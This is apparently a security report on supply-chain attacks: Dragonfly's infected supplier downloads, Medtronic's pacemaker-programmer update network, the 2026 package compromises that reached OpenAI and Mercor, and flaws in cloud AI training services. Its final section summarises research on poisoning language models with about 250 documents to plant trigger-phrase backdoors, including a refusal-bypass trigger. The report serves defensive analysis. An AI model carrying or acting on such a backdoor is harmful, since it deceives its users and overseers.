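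Both groups relied on being able to load a new program onto a controller. At the refinery, a key left in program mode allowed this. The utilities' controllers also accepted changes remotely, and the agencies recommend setting controllers with a physical switch to "run".

But the refinery's attackers first had to take over one of its own workstations, while the utilities' controllers accepted connections from an outside workstation. Better protection for the utilities' own workstations would not have stopped this. The controller, or a gateway in front of it, needed to check which machine was connecting. The same applies to an AI laboratory if the password or key for its training system works from any computer. A thief who obtains the key elsewhere can then use it without access to the researchers' machines, however well the laboratory protects them.

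## Software updates: the Dragonfly campaign and Medtronic's pacemaker programmers

Attackers who get malware into a supplier's software don't have to find exposed controllers and connect to them, as the attackers who targeted US utilities did, because customers download and install the software themselves. A group known as Dragonfly did this with at least three European suppliers of industrial technology in 2013 and 2014. In 2018 Medtronic, which makes pacemakers, shut down the network that delivered software to its maintenance tools. Researchers had found that attackers could misuse the network, though Medtronic knew of no attack.

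### Three suppliers and their downloads

The Dragonfly group had been active since at least 2011, according to *Dragonfly*, an analysis of the campaign by the security company Symantec. The group sent infected emails to energy companies, then infected websites that people in the industry were likely to visit, and finally tampered with software that suppliers offered for download. Symantec thinks the suppliers were a weak point because they were usually smaller and less well protected than the energy companies they served.

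US prosecutors say the hackers worked for the FSB, Russia's security service. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2021), unsealed in March 2022 on the same day as the TRITON charges, names three officers. These are also allegations, and the three men are presumed innocent.

The US government did not publish the suppliers' names at first. According to ICS-CERT's *ICS Focused Malware (Update A)* (2014), infrastructure operators could find them on a restricted website. A security specialist objected to this approach, arguing that wide press coverage would probably reach most of the affected plants. In October 2014, Netresec's *Full Disclosure of Havex Trojans* published the names.

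| Supplier | Infected software | When customers could download it |
|---|---|---|
| MESA Imaging, Switzerland | Driver for an industrial camera | At least six weeks in June and July 2013 |
| eWON, Belgium | Program for connecting to its remote-maintenance service | Ten days in January 2014 |
| MB Connect Line, Germany | Three programs from a maker of industrial routers | 16 to 23 April 2014 |

The eWON case involved two maintenance channels, a software download and a remote-access service. Engineers install eWON's program to connect to industrial machines through the service, and the attackers replaced that program with an infected version. eWON found that the malware could, under limited conditions, compromise a customer's login for the service, so installing the program might have exposed the machines as well as the engineer's laptop. It is unclear whether the attackers ever used such a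 login. eWON discovered the tampering quickly, but customers had already downloaded 250 copies of the infected program.

According to prosecutors, in August 2012 the attackers obtained the website administrator's password at a supplier identified only as Company Two, and in November they downloaded copies of its software. By 2013 the company was unknowingly offering customers an infected driver. The driver suggests that Company Two was MESA Imaging, but prosecutors describe a global automation company, which doesn't fit a camera maker well. Investigators later found the infected software on a control device at a US power plant, so the malware had spread beyond office computers.

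The indictment confirms the widely quoted figure of more than 17,000 infected devices, but this total covers every method the group used to spread its malware, including emails and infected websites. It is therefore wrong to cite it as the number infected through updates, which is unknown. The 250 eWON downloads suggest the number could be much smaller, although the other suppliers' customers may have downloaded more.

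### What Havex collected

The malware in the downloads, called Havex, let the attackers get back into an infected computer and install other programs. It also collected lists of files and installed software, email address books, and the settings for private network connections. Prosecutors say it could also copy login credentials.

One component searched the local network for servers using OPC, a standard that lets software from different manufacturers exchange data with industrial control systems. According to ICS-CERT's *ICS Focused Malware* (2014), it recorded each server's name, its vendor and whether it was running. It could also list the server's tags, the names of individual data points such as a temperature or a valve position. The list would help someone plan an attack because it roughly shows what a plant measures and controls.

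ICS-CERT found nothing in the versions it analysed that could control the equipment or change its settings. In its tests, however, the searching component intermittently crashed several common OPC products. A crash could cut off other programs that depended on those products for data, so the attackers might have disrupted a plant by accident while spying on it. There is no public evidence that this happened.

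Symantec nevertheless warned that the group could have sabotaged energy supplies. This is consistent with ICS-CERT's finding, because Symantec was describing what the attackers' access made possible, and they could have used Havex to install something more destructive. Prosecutors charge the officers with conspiring to damage an energy facility, but describe the aim as maintaining hidden access that would let Russia cause damage if it wished. The evidence for spying is strong, but the attackers do not seem to have attempted sabotage.

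The group's methods changed after 2014. It sent deceptive emails to more than 3,300 people at over 500 organisations and infected websites that engineers read. In one case it reached the business network of a Kansas nuclear plant, though the Department of Justice notes that those computers had no direct connection to the control equipment. The group still went through suppliers. From 2016, according to CISA, the FBI and DOE, it broke into vendors and integrators first, then used their systems to reach energy companies.

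### Updating after an infected update

In 2014, ICS-CERT advised keeping software up to date, even though updates had just spread the Havex malware. A customer who promptly followed that advice while an infected update was available would have installed Havex. The advice was probably still right, because most updates are genuine, and a plant that stopped installing them would leave known flaws unfixed to avoid a rare malicious file.

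ICS-CERT left much of the checking to suppliers. It recommended digital signatures, and advised suppliers without them to compare the files on their public servers with originals kept in a secure store. This comparison takes little effort, and it would probably have exposed all three infected downloads unless the attackers had also changed the originals. ICS-CERT also tested 16 common antivirus products on Havex, and most detected it. But security companies had studied the malware by then, so the result is weak evidence of what a customer's antivirus would have caught in 2013.

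In 2022 CISA, FBI and DOE told energy companies to test patches in a separate environment before installing them. An ordinary test of whether the equipment still works could easily have missed Havex, because the malware did not need to interfere with anything. A test that also recorded outgoing connections would have had a better chance of detecting it, since the infected driver tried to contact the attackers' servers after installation.

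Waiting before installing an update helps only if someone discovers the problem and announces it during the wait. eWON published an incident report in the same month as the attack, so a plant that held new software for a few weeks might have heard about the problem in time. MB Connect Line published its report in September 2014, five months after its infected files had been available, so a short delay would not have been enough unless the company had warned its customers privately.

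### The weakness in Medtronic's update network

A pacemaker programmer is a portable computer that clinicians use to read a heart device's performance data, check its battery and adjust its settings, both when they implant the device and at later check-ups. Medtronic's staff can also use it to update the software inside the implant. Its role is roughly that of an engineering workstation, with the heart device in place of the controller.

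Hospitals could update two Medtronic programmers, the CareLink 2090 and the CareLink Encore 29901, over the company's Software Distribution Network. Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts, of the security company WhiteScope, found weaknesses in the 2090 and the network. ICS-CERT's *Medtronic 2090 Carelink Programmer Vulnerabilities* (2018) made these public in February. Medtronic judged its existing controls sufficient and planned no update to the programmers, but it strengthened the network's servers and added regular checks for altered files on them. ICS-CERT wrote at the time that nobody could exploit the flaws remotely.

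Further review found a more serious problem. The programmer set up a protected connection to Medtronic before downloading an update, but it did not confirm that the connection was still active when the download began. It also relied on that connection to guarantee that the software was genuine, without adequately checking the software itself. An attacker in the right position on the network could therefore have supplied different software. AusCERT's *Medtronic 2090 Carelink Programmer Vulnerabilities* (2020), a copy of the later US advisory, includes this finding but still ends with the old statement that the flaws are not remotely exploitable. The newer finding is more reliable because Medtronic accepted it and acted on it.

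Researchers discussed the problem at the Black Hat security conference in August 2018. *Medtronic disables pacemaker programmer updates over hack concern* (Finkle, 2018) reports that Medtronic kept online updates running until shortly before the October announcement. The company said it had tightened its controls and was monitoring for malicious activity. After another review with the researchers and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), it concluded that the update process might lead to patient harm.

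The FDA published its own notice on 11 October. The agency had confirmed that an unauthorised person could change how the programmer worked, or change the implanted device during surgery or a follow-up visit, according to DAIC's *FDA Says Medtronic is Updating Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of its Implantable Cardiac Device* (2018). An attacker who tampered with a programmer could harm a patient only when a clinician used it on them.

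### Closing the network and reopening it

Medtronic switched off online updates on the day of the FDA's notice, six days after the FDA approved the change. Anyone who pressed the button to install software from Medtronic would now get an error message, and Medtronic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2018) told hospitals that a company representative would deliver future updates in person, on a USB device. The programmers did not need a network connection for their normal work, so clinicians could keep using them.

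Finkle reports about 34,000 affected programmers, which matches the recall records. RegDataLab's *Z-0406-2019* (2018) lists 30,172 units of the 2090 model, and FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Medtronic CareLink Encore 29901 Programmer* (2018) lists 4,072 of the Encore, for a total of 34,244 worldwide. The FDA classed the action as a recall, but hospitals did not have to return the programmers. Medtronic also told doctors not to replace or reprogram any implants because of the problem.

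Medtronic had received no reports of an attack or of patient harm, and it said the same when it reopened the network. The lack of reports is reassuring, but a programmer that could not properly check where its software came from might have shown users no sign of a successful attack.

Repairing the programmers took much longer than closing the network. Medtronic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2019), sent in September, announced a security update that would also support future software installations. Representatives or authorised staff had to install it on each machine in person at this stage, because Medtronic had closed the network as unsafe and needed the update to make it safe again.

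Medtronic restored online updating by 30 January 2020, more than fifteen months after the shutdown. An update from that day in its bulletin, *CareLink™ 2090 and CareLink Encore™ 29901 programmers* (2018), announced that Medtronic had dealt with the vulnerabilities. Customers in some countries heard later. Medtronic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2020), published by the Swiss regulator, is dated March, and Health Canada's *CareLink 2090 Programmer* (2020) lists 27 August as the date Canadian notification began.

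### The cost of closing an update channel

Closing the network removed a route that an attacker could have used to reach thousands of programmers, but it also stopped Medtronic from sending an urgent fix to all of them at once. A representative would have had to visit each hospital, and the hospitals visited last would have stayed vulnerable longest.

In March 2019, five months into the shutdown, Medtronic disclosed a flaw in the wireless link between programmers and certain implanted defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms with an electric shock. Medtronic (2019) said that an implant would receive its new software automatically when clinicians next connected to it at a check-up. The programmers needed updating too, so any delay in getting software to them could also have delayed protection for patients.

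The shutdown probably did not slow that repair much. By March 2020 online updates were available again, but Medtronic was still waiting for software to fix the wireless flaw. Health Canada recorded approval for the first of a series of fixes later that year. If the software had been ready in the summer of 2019, representatives would have had to carry it to more than 34,000 machines.

Medtronic was well placed to close its online update channel. The programmers worked offline, the company already had staff who could deliver software by hand, and no urgent fix was ready to send. It could also repair the programmers without touching any implants. Abbott had a harder task in August 2017, when it recalled about 465,000 pacemakers to install a security update in the implants themselves (Brennan, 2018, *FDA Warns of Cyber Vulnerability in Medtronic Implantable Cardiac Devices*). Medtronic could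 manage without online updates, so it should arguably have closed the network in August 2018, when researchers were already discussing the flaw in public, rather than in October.

Delivering updates by hand also has risks, because an infected USB device can carry malware into a hospital, much as a vendor's laptop can carry it into a plant. Medtronic described its USB devices as secured, and tampering with them one at a time would have been slower than attacking a network. The switch to USB was probably safer overall, but it relied on the company keeping control of the devices and the people carrying them.

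Hand delivery would not have stopped an attack like Dragonfly's either. An attacker could substitute Medtronic's software on its way to the programmer, but Dragonfly changed the files at the supplier, so even a perfectly secure connection would have delivered the infected version. If an attacker had altered Medtronic's original software, its representatives would have copied the malware onto their USB devices and installed it. An update channel needs protection against both kinds of attack. The checks on stored files that Medtronic added in February 2018 addressed changes to the original software, and its later repair to the programmers mainly addressed substitution in transit.

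AI laboratories face the same choice about software packages, and the package compromises of 2026 made it more pressing. A laboratory can stop its package mirror from fetching new versions and keep using the copies it has. This blocks a malicious release, but it also blocks the corrected version that follows, and it does not help if the mirror already holds the bad copy. To keep the mirror closed safely for long, the laboratory would need a separate way to bring in urgent fixes, with someone checking each one.

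### What the FDA now requires

US law now requires manufacturers to plan for updates before they can sell a new connected medical device. Congress added the requirement to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act as section 524B in December 2022, and it took effect in March 2023. It covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack.

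A manufacturer applying to the FDA must submit a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after its device goes on sale. It must also list the device's software components, so that people can check whether a flaw in a widely used package affects the device. The manufacturer must provide updates for both the device and related systems. It must fix known, unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular schedule that it can justify, and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible, outside that schedule.

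The FDA's guidance counts update servers among the related systems, so a manufacturer has to secure the update channel as well as the device. That duty would cover a weakness like the one in Medtronic's network. The law does not require online delivery, so a company could still close its network and send representatives to install updates by USB. But a long closure would be harder to justify if a critical fix were ready and thousands of hospitals were waiting for a visit.

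These duties apply when a manufacturer seeks authorisation for a device. They do not automatically cover products that the FDA authorised before March 2023, although the law can cover an older product if a later change requires a new application. Hospitals may therefore continue to use some connected devices whose makers never had to show the FDA such a plan.

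## Compromised code packages at OpenAI and Mercor, 2026

Between March and May 2026, attackers put malware into LiteLLM, Axios and TanStack, three widely used sources of ready-made code. Malicious versions of Axios and TanStack ran on OpenAI's machines, and the LiteLLM compromise led to a breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to several leading AI laboratories. Software companies usually install outside code automatically, and may do so many times a day without anyone looking at it. The attackers exploited this practice. In the earlier cases, someone in a hospital had to press a button before a Medtronic programmer would fetch new software, and an engineer had to choose to install the industrial suppliers' downloads that Dragonfly had infected.

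### How a build system installs packages

A build system is a set of automated jobs that turn developers' code into finished software. When a developer changes the code, the system typically starts a temporary machine, downloads the outside packages the project needs, and runs tests. It may then sign the result and publish it. JavaScript packages mostly come from a public registry called npm, and Python packages from one called PyPI. Packages can require other packages, so developers who choose a dozen may end up installing hundreds.

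Developers can pin a package, which means specifying its exact version. If they request the newest version instead, a build may contain code published only minutes earlier. An attacker who publishes an altered release under a trusted package's name can therefore get it into every unpinned build that runs before the registry removes it.

The altered code may run even before the project uses it. npm has long let a package run a script during installation, and GitHub, which owns npm, says attackers use these scripts to steal credentials immediately. Such a script generally has the same permissions as the job that installed it. A job that publishes software needs a publishing credential, and a job that signs an application needs the signing certificate, so malware in either job may be able to copy that credential or certificate.

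LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects applications to AI services, had this weakness in its build system. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explains that every build step shared one environment, which also held long-lived credentials for publishing new releases. One step ran Trivy, a program that scans code for security flaws, and LiteLLM had not pinned the build to a specific version of it. Attackers had already compromised Trivy. As far as LiteLLM can tell, the altered scanner ran as usual and gave the attackers the publishing credentials.

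A security scanner does not need publishing credentials. If LiteLLM had run the scanner in a separate environment without them, the same malicious code could not have taken them. LiteLLM has since begun separating its tests, scans and releases, and is replacing the long-lived credentials with temporary ones.

### Axios in OpenAI's signing workflow

Axios is a JavaScript library that programs use to send requests over the web. It has more than 100 million downloads a week. In late March, attackers took over the npm account of one of its lead maintainers and published two versions of the library that installed a remote-control program, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* (2026). The versions were available for only a few hours, but the security company Huntress found signs of compromise on 135 machines.

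Google linked the campaign to a North Korean group, according to Axios' *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026). SecurityWeek notes that this group mostly seeks cryptocurrency and other money, so OpenAI may have been one of many victims rather than the intended target.

On 31 March, an automated workflow at OpenAI downloaded one of the malicious versions and ran it. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), published ten days later, explains that the company used this workflow to sign its Mac applications, including ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. Code signing adds a cryptographic mark that shows which publisher released the software. By default, a Mac also refuses to open a downloaded application unless it has passed an Apple check called notarization. The workflow had access to what it needed to sign and notarize applications.

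OpenAI thinks the attackers probably did not get the certificate. It cites when the malware ran, when the certificate was loaded into the job, the order of the job's steps, and "other mitigating factors" that it does not describe. This presumably means the malware ran before the certificate was loaded. The explanation is plausible because OpenAI could have checked it against its own records. But OpenAI has not published the sequence of events, so outsiders cannot tell how close the attackers came to getting the certificate.

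The company blamed a misconfigured workflow and named two errors. The workflow identified one of its components by a floating tag, which the publisher can move to newer code, instead of a fingerprint that matches only one version. It also set no minimum age for new packages. The second error is easier to assess, because even a one-day wait would have outlasted the few hours the malicious versions were available.

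OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway because it could not rule out that its analysis was wrong and that a thief could sign malware to look like a genuine OpenAI application. The main drawback was that Mac users had to update their applications by 8 May, after which the old versions might stop working.

OpenAI worked with Apple to stop new notarizations under the old certificate, so that a Mac would block a newly forged application unless its user deliberately overrode the protection. It delayed revoking the certificate because macOS might then have blocked legitimate copies that people were downloading or opening for the first time. OpenAI also reviewed past notarizations and found no unexpected ones. This was a sensible compromise, since it removed most of the danger within days and still gave users about four weeks to update.

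The malware got as far as the workflow for signing OpenAI's desktop applications. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had compromised its systems or intellectual property. Its account does not mention model weights, but they would presumably count as intellectual property, and nothing in the account suggests that the signing workflow had access to them.

### TanStack on two employees' computers

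TanStack is a collection of packages for building web applications. On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026). They ran their own code inside TanStack's build system and took the temporary credential it used for publishing, so they did not need to steal a maintainer's password. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarises the project's own review, which traced the attack partly to unsafe workflow settings. LiteLLM's planned switch to temporary credentials would help against theft, but an attacker inside the build system at the right moment could still use one.

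All 84 versions carried valid provenance attestations, which are signed records of where and how a package was built. VentureBeat (2026) describes this as a first for self-spreading malware on npm. The records were accurate, because TanStack's build system had produced the packages, but they could not show whether the code was safe.

The security company StepSecurity detected the attack within 20 minutes. By then the malware was stealing credentials, and within hours it spread to more than 160 packages, including some from the French AI laboratory Mistral AI. Researchers at Wiz, another security company, attributed the attack with high confidence to TeamPCP, the group that other researchers had linked to the LiteLLM compromise. OSV's *MAL-2026-3495* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, warns users to treat any computer that had the package as fully compromised.

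Two OpenAI employees had such computers. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers got into a limited number of the internal code repositories that those employees could use and copied some credentials, but no other information or code. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data, production systems or intellectual property, altered its software, or used the stolen credentials afterwards.

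OpenAI isolated the affected machines and accounts, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the deployment of new code. It has not said which systems the stolen credentials could have opened. The phrase "limited credential material" could describe a key to a test server or a key to the training system, so it does not show how close the attackers came to the weights. OpenAI's statement that nobody misused the credentials is reassuring, but it came only two days after the attack. At Grafana Labs, whose *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* covers the same attack, outside investigators did not begin work until 1 June.

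The repositories also contained signing certificates for OpenAI's Windows, Mac and iPhone applications, and the company lists Android among the affected platforms. OpenAI replaced the certificates and gave Mac users until 12 June to update. Their previous deadline, set after the Axios incident, had passed three days before the TanStack attack.

OpenAI again called replacing the certificates a precaution, but it had less reason for confidence than after the Axios compromise, when it could argue from the timing that the attackers had probably missed the certificate. After the TanStack compromise, it reported no misuse of the certificates but gave no comparable reason to think the attackers hadn't copied them.

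### The settings that had not arrived

After the Axios incident, OpenAI had started setting a minimum age for new packages, installing software to check their provenance, and strengthening the protection of credentials in its build system. It was introducing these changes in phases, and the two employees' devices did not yet have the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download.

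This is probably true because of the minimum package age. StepSecurity detected the malicious packages so quickly that even a one-day wait would have given OpenAI plenty of warning. Provenance checks would have been much less useful because the packages had valid attestations. But the minimum age was not in force on the two devices, so the incident is evidence that OpenAI's rollout was too slow, and does not directly test the minimum age itself.

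A gradual rollout is normal because new package settings can break engineers' work, but almost six weeks had passed since the malicious Axios version ran. OpenAI could arguably have started with the employees who had access to signing certificates, or moved the certificates out of ordinary code repositories. Either step would have made the compromise of two laptops less serious.

Since July, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing package updates, has by default waited three days before proposing ordinary new versions. It proposes security fixes immediately, which largely avoids the delay to urgent fixes that Medtronic risked when it closed its network.

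Waiting to install new releases should prevent many more infections than it causes, even if every company does it. A malicious release may take longer to discover when fewer people are running it, but security companies also inspect new releases themselves, so discovery doesn't depend entirely on victims.

GitHub also announced that version 12 of npm would turn off installation scripts by default, although developers can approve particular ones because several popular packages need them. This removes the fastest way for malware to start, but malicious code can still run when a program uses the package. A third change, introduced in May, gives projects the option to require a person's approval before a new version becomes public. If TanStack had been using that option, the attackers would have needed more than the build system's credential.

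### From LiteLLM to Mercor

On 24 March, the attackers who had taken LiteLLM's publishing credentials used them to release two malicious versions of the package that could steal passwords and keys from any machine that installed them. PyPI blocked the versions after about 40 minutes, but people and automated systems had already downloaded them nearly 47,000 times, according to VentureBeat.

FutureSearch, a company outside the LiteLLM project, was the first to report the compromised package to PyPI. Its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how someone using the project owner's account closed the public discussion of the problem while hundreds of bots filled it with spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers very likely controlled the owner's account as well.

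LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that customers who ran its official ready-made server image were safe because that image pinned exact versions. The people at risk had installed LiteLLM without specifying a version, or had installed another package that required LiteLLM without specifying one. Some of them may not have known that they were using LiteLLM.

Mercor was one of the companies that installed a malicious version. It recruits specialists in fields such as medicine and law to produce data that improves AI models, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). According to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), Mercor was the first organisation to officially confirm being a victim of TeamPCP's campaign.

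Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), filed with the state of Massachusetts, places the intruder's access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March. The malicious release had been available for less than an hour, but the credentials it stole could keep working until somebody replaced them. Mercor says that it detected and blocked the activity quickly, but this seems to overstate the speed of its response, since the intrusion may have lasted six days.

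### What the attackers claimed and what Mercor confirmed

Lapsus$, a gang that steals data and demands money for it, claimed responsibility for the breach and said it had taken as much as four terabytes, but Mercor has confirmed much less. It is unclear how the gang got the data, though researchers think it was working with TeamPCP.

| Material | Lapsus$'s claim | Mercor's confirmation |
|---|---|---|
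| All data | Up to 4 terabytes | The intruder downloaded data, but Mercor gives no total |
| Source code | 939 gigabytes | No specific statement |
| Personal information | A user database of 211 gigabytes | Sensitive information about a "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts |
| Interview recordings and identity documents | About 3 terabytes | No specific statement |

Some press reports have treated the gang's claims as established. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Mercor found about four terabytes exposed, then attributes the detailed figures to court filings and the hackers. It also dates LiteLLM's malicious release three days too late. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that Mercor did not immediately respond to questions about the claims.

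Lapsus$ did publish samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest that the gang had some real data, but they don't show how much.

The very limited subset that Mercor described could also be a large number of people. A lawsuit filed on 1 April alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud, which would be less than 1% of Mercor's experts.

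### The laboratories' response

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to a Wired report cited in TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). OpenAI said it was investigating but did not pause its projects. The Next Web reports that Anthropic was also investigating but had not commented publicly, so its response is less certain. The same article describes Google as "understood to be" assessing the breach.

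Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta later said it had ended the relationship after a security review. This is hard to reconcile with Mercor's (2026) June statement that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us". Perhaps Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab.

The laboratories worried about their training methods as well as personal data. A company that commissions training data has to explain what it wants, so Mercor's files could show how a customer selects examples and how it tells experts to grade a model's answers. A competitor could learn from these instructions without seeing the model's weights. Information from Mercor also reportedly helped outsiders locate a restricted Anthropic model a few weeks later.

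It is still unclear how much of this material the attackers took. VentureBeat says the stolen data included references to Meta's training methods, but gives no evidence. Mercor says the effect on customer information was very limited because many customers have its experts work on the customers' own platforms. This is plausible, but Mercor has a strong commercial interest in reassuring its customers. It says it gave each customer findings about that customer's own data, so the laboratories probably know more than the public does.

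### Whether anyone altered training data

Nobody has shown publicly that the intruder altered training data at Mercor. Mercor's notice and its June statement describe access and downloading but do not mention changes to data. They also do not say that investigators looked for changes and found none, so alteration cannot be ruled out from the public evidence.

Lapsus$'s involvement makes it seem unlikely that anyone altered the training data. The group makes money by threatening to publish or sell what it has stolen, and secretly changing a few training examples would not help with that. The intruder also had less than a week, and could not have used Mercor's systems alone to change data that customers kept on their own platforms.

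But Mercor would have been useful to an intruder with a different aim, because its experts produce data for the later, mostly private stages of training. A small change to that data might be enough to affect a model, although the Anthropic experiments with 250 malicious documents concerned an earlier stage, so that number may not apply.

Of the three compromises, this one came closest to a training run, because some of what Mercor produces is used in training. The intruder still had no known access to a laboratory's weights or to the machines that train them. To check for alterations, a laboratory could compare the data it received from Mercor after 24 March with the experts' original submissions, if Mercor had kept copies that the intruder could not change.

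## Training and fine-tuning services on cloud platforms

Cloud companies rent out machines for training AI models and let customers run their own code on these machines. In 2024 security researchers showed that jobs on two of these services, SAP AI Core and Google's Vertex AI, could access far more than they needed. An attacker may not have to break out of a job, because training that works as designed will still produce a bad model from bad data.

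### What a training job may do

Customers have the least freedom with managed fine-tuning, where they only upload examples. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a service in which the customer runs no code on the training machines and gets an identifier for calling the new model instead of its weights.

On Vertex AI, a custom training job is a program that the customer supplies and Google runs, according to Unit 42's *ModeLeak*. The program has to read training data, which is often in the customer's other storage, so it runs under an account with access to that storage. When training ends, the new model goes into a registry, a catalogue from which the customer can deploy models. A custom job can therefore read sensitive data, run any code, and write weights that other systems will later load.

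A plant gives a similar combination of permissions to the few employees who use its engineering workstation, but a cloud company gives it to customers it may know little about, whose jobs often share equipment. The company can't forbid unfamiliar code without making the service useless, so it has to rely on the barriers around each job.

### SAP AI Core

SAP, a German business-software company, offers a service called AI Core for training and running models. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how the security company's researchers started with a basic customer account and an ordinary job. SAP restricted which parts of its network the job could contact and rejected most of the risky settings the researchers requested, but it overlooked one that freed the job from the network restrictions.

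Several services on the internal network did not check who was connecting. Some held other customers' code and training data. Another gave the researchers administrator rights over the cluster, the group of machines on which customers' jobs ran. An attacker with those rights could have copied other customers' models, tampered with their data or changed their models' answers. The same access exposed the keys that customers had stored for outside services such as Amazon's cloud, so an intrusion could have spread well beyond SAP. At Petro Rabigh, the attackers similarly met little resistance once they had crossed a badly configured barrier.

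Wiz reported its findings on 25 January 2024. SAP fixed the first flaw three weeks later and replaced the exposed credentials, but within two weeks Wiz had found two more flaws that got around the fix. SAP had repaired everything by 15 May, and Wiz published its account in July. Wiz thought that stronger internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident, but it does not report whether SAP added such protection. It says that no customer data was compromised, which presumably means that nobody misused the access, since the researchers had been able to list customers' files.

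### Vertex AI in 2024

Unit 42 disclosed two flaws in Vertex AI in November 2024. The first concerned custom training jobs, which ran under an account that Google managed. By default, this account could read, change and delete all the stored files in the customer's project, the workspace that holds a customer's cloud resources. It could also read every table in the project's main database service. An employee whose only permission was to start a training job could have used the job to gain the same access.

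The second flaw concerned models already in service. Unit 42 deployed a tampered model in its own test project and found that the model's account could copy every other model deployed there. The copies included adapters, small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a large language model. Google had disabled the export button for these fine-tuned models, but the account could read the adapter files directly from storage.

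The Vertex AI flaws were less serious than those in SAP AI Core because they exposed only models in the same project, whereas a job on SAP AI Core could reach other customers' models. But exploiting the Vertex AI flaws did not require a malicious employee. A data scientist might have downloaded a tampered model from a public repository and deployed it in good faith, which would have given its maker access to the company's other models.

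Unit 42 reports that Google fixed "these specific issues" but does not describe the changes. Unit 42 advises customers to keep test projects separate from live ones and to let very few people deploy models alongside sensitive ones.

### Further disclosures in 2026

A flaw that Unit 42 reported to Google in March 2026 let an outsider replace a customer's model during upload. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* explains that Google's upload software did not check who owned the storage it used as a staging area. The attacker needed no access to the customer's project, only its identifier, which is often public. The attack worked against customers who relied on Google's default storage and had not yet used it in the region where they were uploading. The attacker had only a few seconds to make the switch.

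Google made the storage names unpredictable on 31 March and added an ownership check on 15 April. The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026) reports that Unit 42 had seen no attacker use the flaw. Unit 42 found the flaw with help from a language model, which sped up code analysis that used to take days, and attackers can presumably use the same help.

The replaced model could also read the weights of the customer's other deployed models. It ran under a service account with the same name as the one in Unit 42's 2024 research, which suggests that Google had closed the path Unit 42 found but had not sufficiently narrowed what the account could read.

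Unit 42 also found overly broad default permissions in Vertex AI's service for running AI agents, which does not train models. *Double Agents* reports that an agent's default account could read all the stored files in the customer's project and some of Google's private software. Google changed how customers deploy agents, explained the accounts more fully in its documentation, and advised customers to create accounts with narrower permissions. That advice is sound, but it leaves customers to restrict the permissions themselves. The argument for shipping industrial controllers with safe settings also applies to these default accounts.

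These disclosures all concern Google, partly because Unit 42 chose to study its platform, so they are not evidence that other providers' services are safer.

Nobody has publicly reported the theft of a frontier laboratory's weights through a customer's training or fine-tuning job. The models exposed at SAP and Google were ones customers had trained, fine-tuned or deployed. An adapter would be of limited use without the large model it modifies, but Unit 42 warns that an adapter could reveal sensitive information about the customer's training data.

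### How many poisoned documents it takes

An attacker can alter a model through its training data instead of its storage. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiments with 250 malicious documents that Banerjee and Aarne cite. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

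Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more data, so under that assumption they would be harder to poison. Souly and colleagues tested this by training models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and also tried half and double that amount for the two smaller sizes. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

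The backdoor was simple and made the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. Inserting it failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the attack had required 0.1% of the training text, the attacker would have had to supply roughly 600 times as much.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They got similar results with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service. A customer therefore can't count on a large amount of clean data to dilute a small number of poisoned examples.

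Banerjee and Aarne take the study by Souly and colleagues to suggest that a small number of samples can poison a model of any size, but the experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters. Producing gibberish is also much simpler than, for example, writing insecure code only for a particular company, and Souly and colleagues do not know whether more complex behaviours need more documents.

It is also unclear whether such a backdoor would survive the rest of a laboratory's training. Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the backdoor slowly weakened as they continued training the model on clean text. They did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive realistic safety training afterwards, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. The study is strong evidence that poisoning does not get harder in proportion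 to the amount of training data, but it does not demonstrate a complete attack on a commercial model.

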